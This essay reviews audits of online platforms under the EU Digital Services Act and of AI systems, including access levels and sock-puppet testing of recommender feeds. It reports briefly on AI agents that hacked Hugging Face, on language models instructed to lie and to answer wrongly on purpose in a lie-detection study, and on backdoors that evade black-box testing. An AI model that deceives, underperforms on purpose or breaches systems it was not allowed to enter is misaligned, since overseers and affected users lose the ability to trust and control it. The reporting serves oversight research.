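| No profiled advertising to minors | Stated that it had validated the sorting of minors from adults, without giving a method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | Gave no conclusion on a related duty to protect minors, so age detection went unexamined |
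| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible for the campaign's data | Tested that the system blocked advertisements containing banned keywords |

EY's test on YouTube came closest to an experiment, but EY did not report the size of the effect. Switching off an option has an influence whether it changes 2 or 80 of the next 100 recommendations, but it gives the user much control only if it changes 80. For Facebook and Instagram, EY described almost identical procedures and conclusions, although people use the two platforms differently.

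The checks on minors' advertising have a similar gap. EY wrote that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", which could mean 99 percent or 80 percent. Among a million minors, the system would treat 10,000 as adults at 99 percent accuracy and 200,000 at 80 percent. On Meta's platforms, a 13-year-old who enters a false year of birth counts as an adult, and Meta still complies under EY's criterion.

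None of the checks on sensitive data would catch a proxy. For example, an advertiser who cannot select people with diabetes may be able to select people interested in glucose monitors. Solarova and colleagues note more generally that an advertising system can achieve prohibited targeting through permitted settings, which neither a list of allowed categories nor a keyword filter would reveal.

They also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube and Meta's platforms received positive ones on claims with no better support. This discourages candor, since a candid auditor makes its client look worse than a competitor whose auditor wrote with more confidence. The pattern is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's rules. A negative conclusion requires reasonable assurance that the platform broke the rule, which a lack of evidence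 cannot provide, and the same lack of evidence should have ruled out the positive conclusions.

The pattern comes from a small sample. KPMG audited only TikTok among the four platforms, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of candour from differences between the two firms or the platforms. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and YouTube's accuracy figures may be in a confidential annex. Their sample also leaves out X, which had the most critical auditor in the first round.

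Other comparisons support the finding that auditors apply uneven standards. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked eight platforms' rules on labelling paid posts by influencers. All eight passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some were more rigorous than others. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines all 19 first-round reports and finds significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

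### Letting the platform define the standard

The unevenness comes partly from the wording of the Act. For example, it requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no time limit. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY audited Facebook against the legal text and, where available, Meta's own definitions. Meta had defined "timely" as within 72 hours. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would not interpret the law, and EY stated that Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

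The Commission's rules partly encourage this by directing auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, though auditors may comment on a benchmark they think is too weak. Holznagel argues that an auditor who never interprets the Act ends up testing whether the company complies with its own reading of the Act. He accepts that auditors who interpret it themselves would disagree with each other, as lower courts do, but expects the disagreement to help settle what the law requires.

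For example, campaign groups had complained that when Facebook users switched off profiling, their choice did not persist. EY did not raise the problem because it had never asked whether the Act requires the choice to last. It accepted the option's existence as enough.

The auditors were most cautious about the algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems. KPMG's TikTok report and Deloitte's LinkedIn report contain similar statements. EY did inspect the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system to check that its main parameters matched the ones YouTube had published. EY said it was cautious because algorithms may not work as intended and may introduce bias. Holznagel responds that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms.

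This matters most for Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, such as harm to public health or elections. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. Auditors in the first round mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for scoring risks, and seldom checked whether the scores were right.

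The auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress gave no conclusion on these duties. The Commission was investigating these platforms, and the auditors declined to judge the matters under investigation. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. The auditors say they declined because the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

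The stated reason is weak because somebody else may always hold further evidence, and the standard of reasonable assurance allows for that. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Skipping such duties leaves the public without an auditor's view on those where a breach seems most likely.

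### Auditors who found against their clients

The consultancy FTI took a different approach with X and reached conclusions on the systemic-risk duties, even though the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. Some of the conclusions were negative. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but limit their reach, which it counted as a safeguard. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created a risk.

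X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties. Albert reports that X cited the open investigation, the unsettled law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, in 2025, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

Nevertheless, every first-round report except Wikipedia's included a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, by KPMG staff. In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Stripchat received a fully positive one. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports with the others.

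The results look much better when counted duty by duty. KPMG (2026) found that negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 percent between the first and second rounds, while fully positive ones rose from 72 to 79 percent. The two sets of figures are compatible because one failure is enough for a negative overall opinion. If a platform had a 6 percent chance of failing each of 50 unrelated duties, it would fail at least one with probability 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or 95 percent. A negative opinion can therefore reflect a minor lapse or a serious breach. The Google Play audit report (Google, 2025) uses a finer grade, "negative – except for", for partial compliance and shows separately which faults the company has fixed.

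The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 percent is weak evidence that platforms improved. KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it gave some of the grades it counted. Its three categories add up to 100 percent in each year, which suggests that the count omits duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If so, X's change of auditor lowered the share of negative conclusions without any change in how X managed its risks.

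Reports from the third round began to appear in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument. The case shows that an auditor can repeat an unwelcome finding to a paying client without the client acting on it.

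### TikTok's feed, as auditors and the Commission saw it

KPMG's first report on TikTok, dated September 2024, said little about whether the feed was harmful. Because of the Commission's investigation, KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's work to assess and reduce systemic risks. It also gave no assurance on TikTok's algorithms.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding on that question. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more the feed recommends that type, which can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission found fault with both TikTok's assessment of this "rabbit hole" effect and its efforts to reduce it.

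Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender system. The finding is not final, and TikTok can still respond to it. The company called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). Its owner, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

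*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which gave an auditor plenty to question. TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" could harm well-being even when each video was within its rules. But it rated this risk together with other engagement risks, including dangerous challenges and social comparison, as "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them.

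TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is its "dispersion" models, which are meant to keep the feed from showing a run of similar videos. TikTok did not state how much repetition these models allow. To support the lower rating, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the dispersion models deal with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a run of videos on the same theme.

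An auditor could have measured this directly. Under the Commission's rules, auditors are to compare how a platform dealt with a risk before and after it introduced a safeguard, and they have access to testing environments. The auditor might use test accounts to watch five videos about sadness, then count similar videos among the next 100. If the count were 30 with the dispersion models switched off and 18 with them on, the models would be reducing the number of similar videos by two fifths. The auditor could then consider whether 18 was still too many.

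Instead, the Commission had to investigate for itself. It based an earlier preliminary finding, in February 2026, about features such as infinite scroll on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to its questions, published research and interviews with experts. The Commission's summary of this evidence, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design*, does not mention an audit report. Lawmakers wanted audits under the Act to inform the regulator early. According to the public record, the Commission reached its finding on TikTok's feed 26 months after an auditor had declined to reach one.

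### Whether the client's money biases the audit

The DSA forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor also wants next year's contract. Suppose an audit earns a firm €1 million in profit, and the platform renews the contract with 95 percent probability after a mild report and 50 percent after a harsh one. Even with a fixed fee this year, a harsh report lowers the firm's expected profit next year by €450,000 compared with a mild one. EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the firms already had relationships with the platforms, which may add to the pressure.

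The DSA record alone is not enough to determine how strong this effect is. X replaced its critical auditor, but Pornhub received a second negative finding from FTI. Nearly all the auditors reported at least one breach by the company that was paying them, so they were not simply selling clean reports. They were most reluctant to judge open-ended duties, where the law gives no benchmark and a mistake could have serious consequences, but an auditor on a public salary might be reluctant too. Holznagel acknowledges that FTI's findings on X may also have been harsher because X was less compliant.

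Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some plants were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, other inspectors repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

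The experiment shows that the usual arrangement can badly corrupt audits and that changing it can help. But it changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays. An inspector can also catch a false emissions reading by measuring the chimney again, but there is not yet an equivalent check on an auditor's view that a platform's safeguards are "reasonable".

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make the makers of algorithms accountable. The results depend on the institutions around the audits, including who selects and checks the auditors. Four remedies are often proposed, and the EU has adopted parts of some of them.

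Under the DSA, the platform checks its auditor's qualifications. Accreditation would let a public body decide who is qualified. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people involved in algorithm auditing and interviewed ten industry leaders for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which recommends formal evaluation of auditors and, potentially, accreditation. An accrediting body could also withdraw approval from a firm that did poor work, which would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient. Professional supervision has not prevented misconduct in financial auditing, though. Albert notes that the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

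Rotation rules limit how familiar an auditor and a client can become by capping how long they work together. The DSA's ten-year cap is mild. A shorter cap would make renewal worth less to the auditor, but a platform that still chose the successor could use each change to look for a more lenient firm. X's move from FTI to BDO would have satisfied any rotation rule.

Having a regulator assign auditors would address that problem directly, because the platform could no longer reward or punish a particular firm, though it could still bear the cost by paying into a fund. The regulator would need the expertise to match auditors to platforms, and might prefer auditors who avoid political trouble. Solarova and colleagues mention state-funded auditing bodies as another neglected option. None of these changes would be enough if the new auditors still used the platform's definitions and left its algorithms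 untested.

Public disclosure lets outsiders judge the audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose key parts of audit findings for peer review. The DSA already requires platforms to publish the reports, except for confidential material, and requires auditors to attach their contracts. These disclosures let Holznagel discover that EY had agreed not to interpret the law. Publishing the test methods, sample sizes and error rates as well would have let readers check EY's claim about minors on YouTube.

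Assigning auditors to platforms would reduce the conflict of interest most, while disclosure would be the easiest change to add to the present system. Auditors would still need clear criteria under either reform. If the Commission stated how many hours count as "timely", or how a platform must measure repeated exposure, lenient auditors would have less discretion and strict auditors would have less to fear.

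### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

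OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator who works alongside staff for months can notice things that a yearly visitor would miss, including facts that the company left out of its own report. But the comparison with bank examiners makes this arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, while METR's staff have access because Anthropic agreed to give it. The company can also influence what the public learns, as it did by redacting parts of METR's October 2026 assessment.

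The US government is now asking more AI developers to hire outside auditors. In September 2026 several AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors who start before then may at first have to use the companies' own standards, as EY did with Meta's definition of "timely".

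## How much access an audit needs

The DSA gives a platform's auditors a legal right to see almost everything, while most outsiders can only use a system and record what it returns. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries will miss serious faults. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access helps with three audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Deeper access helped most with detecting lies and altered answers, and very little with measuring a gap between two groups.

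### Five levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish five levels of access. To see what each allows, suppose an auditor is testing a hiring tool that scores applications from 0 to 100 and shortlists everyone who scores at least 60.

Black-box access lets an auditor submit applications to a hiring system and see which ones it shortlists, rather than only read what the company chose to publish. This is enough to compare selection rates, or to alter the name on an application and check whether the decision changes. On a recommender system, the auditor can open accounts and record what appears in their feeds.

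Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the scores. Suppose replacing a man's name with a woman's lowers the score from 72 to 64. Both versions make the shortlist, so an auditor who saw only the decisions would find no difference, but the version with the woman's name would miss the shortlist if the employer raised the pass mark to 70. On a recommender system, the predicted probabilities of a click might show that women rarely see a job advertisement because the model predicts they are unlikely to click on it.

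The next level is white-box access without copying, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any analysis on the whole model but can't copy its weights, the numbers set in training. Gradients, for example, show how much the score would change if each input changed slightly, so the auditor can search directly for the changes that most reduce a woman's score instead of trying thousands of applications. The auditor can also train the model further to see what behaviour emerges, or examine its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input. Activations might reveal an applicant's gender even if gender isn't one of the tool's inputs, or a user's religion in a recommender system.

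Full white-box access adds the right to copy the weights. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of access levels, this makes no new kind of test possible. But with a copy of the hiring tool or ranking model, the auditor could run tests without the company watching and keep this year's version to compare with next year's.

Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results. The auditor might learn that the hiring tool was built on ten years of managers' ratings, or that the company had checked for gender bias but never for age bias, and could then use the available queries to test for age bias. A recommender system's documents might show why engineers increased the weight on replies. Brundage and colleagues point out that this level is separate from the others. White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes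 black-box access, but an auditor can have the company's documents without being able to query the system.

Other authors draw the boundaries differently. Brundage and colleagues count a language model's written reasoning as grey-box information, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) allows for it under black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs and settings of a system in use, but not to the model's internals. Businesses that use another company's model typically have this kind of access, so an employer that licenses a hiring tool may have no weights to show its auditor. An audit report should therefore name the access level and list what the auditors received.

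### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why queries alone are not enough. The most general is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A tool that reads 30 yes/no features could receive more than a billion different applications. If a fault affects one application in 100,000, an auditor who sends 10,000 random ones has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs are worth trying. Casper and colleagues cite research in which such testing proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

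Queries also show only how the whole system behaves. A chatbot may refuse a harmful request because of its training or because a separate filter caught it, and an auditor who can only send queries can't test each on its own.

The results of an audit based on queries alone can also mislead, because they depend on the inputs the auditor chose. A system may pass simple tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is biased, and a company that knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them. Explanations based on queries alone often misidentify which inputs caused a decision.

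Finally, if the auditor can report only a list of inputs the model fails on, the company's main option is to retrain the model on them, which may not fix the underlying fault.

Access to a system's internals makes the search for failures much more efficient. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed language models, were first developed on models with public weights. They conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that every audit report should state what access the auditors had.

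The argument about the number of possible inputs is convincing for rare failures but not for averages. The hiring tool described earlier had a gap of 6 percentage points between 500 men and 500 women, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.6 points. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the margin would be about 1.5 points. The number of possible applications does not affect the margin of error, as long as the sample resembles the people who apply.

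Casper and colleagues reviewed what each level of access makes possible. Goyal and colleagues measured how much each level adds to the same audit, which the review did not do.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a probe, instead of a human auditor. The probe learned each audit task from examples with known answers. They gave it different combinations of access, queries and computing power, and tested it on cases it had not seen. They measured computing power by the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe.

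| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting altered answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four large language models |
| Least access | Yes/no predictions | Yes/no predictions | Text of the reply |
| Most access | Raw score and all three hidden layers | Raw score and all three hidden layers | Word probabilities and six hidden layers |
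| Queries allowed | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 up to 3,000 for each language model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

An auditor needs inside access to a model to see the activations of its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between the model's input and its output.

For the fairness task, each classifier took five inputs, including membership of one of two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained the classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding a wide demographic parity gap in some and penalising it in others, so that the probe would have to estimate gaps of many sizes. More queries cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if it had at least 10,000 parameters. More access to internals cut the error by only 1 to 3 points.

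A larger probe also helped, by 2 to 10 points, but this matters less in practice. The probe needed the extra parameters to learn how to calculate the gap between two groups' selection rates from a list of answers, whereas a human auditor can subtract one rate from the other.

For the second task, Goyal and colleagues imagined a dishonest company that receives one application but reports the model's response to a similar one that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They tested whether the probe could tell these altered responses apart from honest ones. Their measure was the probability that the probe would score a random altered response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

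With predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or parameters it had, because a "yes" by itself contains no information about the application that produced it. On average, adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 is better than chance but far from reliable. It includes probes that learned from only one query per model, and more queries helped up to about 100.

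The access needed also depended on how carefully the company cheated. When Goyal and colleagues stopped matching the substitutes for confidence, most substitutes were borderline cases, and an auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the raw score alone. A more determined company could also fake the hidden layers, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a "no" to a "yes".

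The third task is closer to the systems that Casper and colleagues had in mind. Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, labelled simple statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and had to identify the lies. Scored in the same way, it reached 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and the hidden layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and that layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

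More queries could not fully replace access to internals in this task, although access to a single layer provided nearly all the benefit. The benefit also varied between models. With the text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so an access rule that suits one model may not suit another.

The probe did much worse on kinds of lies it had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, the model chose a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test after the user had stated a harmful purpose. The probe did no better than chance on these lies in two of the three models tested, and access to hidden layers made it slightly worse, perhaps because it had learned details specific to the lies in its training data. Casper and colleagues are right that a model's internals can reveal things that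 don't show in its outputs, but an auditor also needs evidence that the method works on the kind of failure being investigated.

### Why causes need more access than gaps

Access to internals added little to the fairness estimates because a demographic parity gap is a property of outputs. If two hiring tools give the same answers to the same applicants, they have the same gap, whatever happens inside them. The auditor's main difficulty is getting enough answers. Some other claims can also be tested from outputs alone. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an image classifier stays accurate when images are noisy. An auditor can test this by adding noise to images and counting the errors.

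Finding the cause of a gap is harder. Suppose two tools both select 20 percent of men and 14 percent of women, but one penalises career breaks and the other penalises membership of women's clubs. An auditor with black-box access can tell them apart by adding a career break to some applications and a women's club to others, but only if the auditor thinks of both possibilities. An auditor who can inspect the model can also look for influences that nobody suspected. In Twitter's audit of its photo cropping, staff needed the model's scores to discover that the rest of the picture was affecting the result.

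Even with access to the weights, an auditor may not be able to tell why a tool penalises career breaks. The tool may have learned to copy past managers' decisions, or an engineer may have chosen training data without checking who was missing from it. These problems need different fixes, and the auditor would need the training data or documentation to tell which one occurred.

Goyal and colleagues' reasoning about outputs applies to any system, but their numbers may not. Their classifiers had five inputs and 56 units in their hidden layers, and the data were synthetic. They trained the probe for the fairness task on 1,155 similar classifiers whose true gaps were known, and no auditor of a commercial hiring tool has such a collection. The gains they report for that task also come from the best of 64 runs at each setting, so a typical run would have had larger errors. Goyal and colleagues say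 that their results do not represent all audit tasks.

A recommender system differs even more from these classifiers. An auditor can send a classifier any input and get an answer at once, but usually can't submit a real user's history to a platform and get the resulting feed. Extra queries therefore take a lot of work, and may not resemble what real users do. The platform has records of what it showed real users, so access to those records could help the auditor more than access to the model's weights.

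An auditor also needs outside-the-box information to measure a hiring tool's error rates, because neither the tool's outputs nor its weights record who was qualified. An auditor who needs little access to a model's internals may still need a lot of information from the company.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over all of an audit's resources together. A company that refuses to open its model might offer many more queries instead. That trade would suit an auditor who is measuring a gap, but not one who suspects the company of altering its answers.

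### Secrecy and ways to protect it

Companies have three main objections to deeper access. A competitor who obtained the weights would get the product without paying to develop it. Training data and logs contain personal information, such as job applications and viewing histories. People could misuse a leaked model, or exploit a leaked ranking formula to push spam up the feed. Casper and colleagues add that an audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management and so lead to legal liability, a motive that companies have less reason to publicize.

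Google argued more broadly in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment gives some support to testing through inputs and outputs, but their experiment on altered answers shows how such testing can fail. Neither experiment tested what access to source code adds.

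Black-box access carries some of the same risks as deeper access. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used ordinary queries to extract training data, work out characteristics of a model or train an imitation of it. Companies already accept these risks when they sell access to their models, so deeper access should be judged by the risk it would add. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to limit that risk.

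Remote execution is one way to let an auditor test a model without releasing its weights. The auditor writes the tests, and the company runs them on its own servers. The auditor may first develop the tests on a mock model with mock data. The auditor can also request each group's selection rate without receiving anyone's application, which can protect applicants' privacy if the groups are large enough to hide individuals.

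Withholding a model's weights does not guarantee that they stay secret. An auditor who sees that the model multiplies an activation of 2 by a weight to get 0.6 can work out that the weight is 0.3. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, though. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They acknowledge that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface is still a research problem.

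Another option is a secure room at the company's offices, where auditors can work with the whole model but can't take it away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Secure rooms give auditors more flexibility than remote execution, but the cost of sending staff could exclude many academics and journalists.

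Confidentiality terms can support either arrangement. Financial auditors already work under contracts, professional standards and laws that restrict how they use a client's information. Casper and colleagues argue that AI companies' employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

These safeguards reasonably address the fear of leaks. Inspectors examine banks and nuclear plants, which also have secrets. But companies still have an interest in avoiding embarrassment, and broad confidentiality terms can serve that interest. A ban on publishing weights protects a trade secret, but a company with the right to remove any non-public information could also keep an awkward finding from the public.

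OpenAI obtained such a right in the summer of 2026, when it let outsiders investigate how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had agreed to answer seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or what fixes the company planned.

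The researchers had extensive outside-the-box access, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But they could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure or query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers as well. The outside researchers could therefore study what the agents had done, but not test how the main model would behave in other circumstances.

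OpenAI had planned for two days of work but went beyond the original terms and invited the researchers back twice to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that concern about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had influenced its judgement calls about drafting and redactions. A legal right of access, like the one the DSA gives platforms' auditors, would reduce this pressure because access would not depend on the company's invitation.

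## Testing a recommender system from outside

Outside researchers can audit a recommender system without the company's invitation, but to compare two feeds they have to know or control what each user did before. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run accounts that imitate users. Other researchers study real people's feeds.

### A sock-puppet audit step by step

An auditor might ask whether a video platform shows more gambling videos to young men than to young women who watch the same things. With a question this specific, the auditor knows which category of video to count, which groups to compare and what must stay equal between them.

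The auditor next creates matched accounts, perhaps ten registered to men and ten to women, all with the same age, city and type of device. This is slow because platforms ask new users for phone numbers and set puzzles to stop automated sign-ups. KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a manual from a Slovak research institute, therefore leaves part of this work to a person. Many YouTube auditors never log in and let the site recognise each puppet by its browser cookies. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) found no significant difference between recommendations to logged-in and cookie-only puppets, but compared only four sets of each.

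New accounts have no history, so the auditor's software creates one, for example by having all twenty watch the same 50 football videos. Chandio and colleagues had test accounts watch 32 videos, then open one more and follow the recommendations from there. Changing the final video affected the popularity of the recommended videos more than changing the 32 before it. Two accounts with nearly the same history can therefore get different recommendations because they watched different videos last.

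The software then scrolls through each feed and saves every video's description, author and time. At 200 videos per account, the auditor must sort 4,000 videos into gambling and everything else. KInIT gives this job to a language model and has people check a sample. In its audit of advertising on TikTok, the model identified the type of advertisement correctly about nine times in ten. The researchers dropped politics as a topic because the model and the human checkers both struggled with it.

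Suppose the ten men's accounts received 24 gambling videos on average and the ten women's received 16. Even identical accounts get different feeds, because platforms test new features on some users and choose some recommendations partly at random. The auditor can measure this noise by comparing the men's accounts with each other, since they are set up identically. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 4 × √(2/10), or about 1.8 videos, and a difference of 8 is very unlikely to be luck. If the standard deviation is 12, the standard error is about 5.4, and luck could plausibly explain the difference.

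The noise can be large. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts that took identical actions and found that the hashtags on the videos each was shown overlapped by only 10 percent on average. New uploads add to the differences if one account runs later than another, so Chandio and colleagues synchronized their puppets to within a few seconds.

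The right comparison depends on the question. In KInIT's advertising audit, researchers tested whether TikTok targets advertisements at minors according to their interests, which the DSA forbids. They took the share of a minor's advertisements that matched the account's interest and subtracted the share on the same topic among minors with other interests. If 30 percent of a fitness fan's advertisements concern fitness, against 12 percent for other minors, the effect is 18 percentage points. They found that TikTok appeared to comply for advertisements bought through its own system, but that influencers' promotions closely followed minors' interests, especially when the influencer had not disclosed the payment. The first DSA auditors had looked mainly at how platforms identify minors, whereas this audit recorded what minors' accounts were shown. But it used only eight accounts, one for each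 combination of two ages and four interests, so the researchers could not measure how much two accounts with the same age and interest differ by chance.

### Amplification and the choice of baseline

Amplification is how much more often a category of content appears in a personalized feed than in a stated baseline feed. If political posts fill 18 percent of a user's personalized feed and 12 percent of the chronological one, the amplification is 18 / 12 = 1.5. Many researchers subtract 1 and report this as +50 percent.

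The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. *Auditing the audits*, a simulation study of audit methods, points out that this baseline is not neutral, because it favours people who post often. Suppose 20 of the 100 accounts a user follows are political, but they post about half as often as the rest. They would fill 12 percent of a chronological feed and 20 percent of a feed that gave each account equal space. A personalized feed with a political share between those two figures would appear to promote politics when compared with the first baseline and to play it down when compared with the second.

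The algorithm can also change the baseline. If its recommendations lead the user to follow more political accounts, the chronological feed becomes more political too. Measured amplification then falls, even though the algorithm has had more influence on what the user sees.

| Baseline for the same personalized feed | Political share of baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 12% | 1.5 |
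| Equal space for every followed account | 20% | 0.9 |
| Chronological feed after the user follows recommended political accounts | 15% | 1.2 |

An audit's result also depends on whether the auditor counts people or posts. *Auditing the audits* simulated feeds for 6,363 French Twitter accounts, ranking posts by how likely each user was to like or repost them. Among far-left users, 9.7 percent fewer saw at least one post by a member of parliament from the left-wing party LFI in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Yet the ranked feeds contained 34.4 percent more of these posts in total, because the users who did see them saw more of them.

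### AI-driven accounts on X

Sock puppets have usually followed simple rules, such as watching any video with a certain hashtag. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, to choose the actions instead. They drew on census and survey data to write 14 personas, each describing a fictional American's age, gender, city, race, education and political outlook. Playing one of these personas, the model chose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

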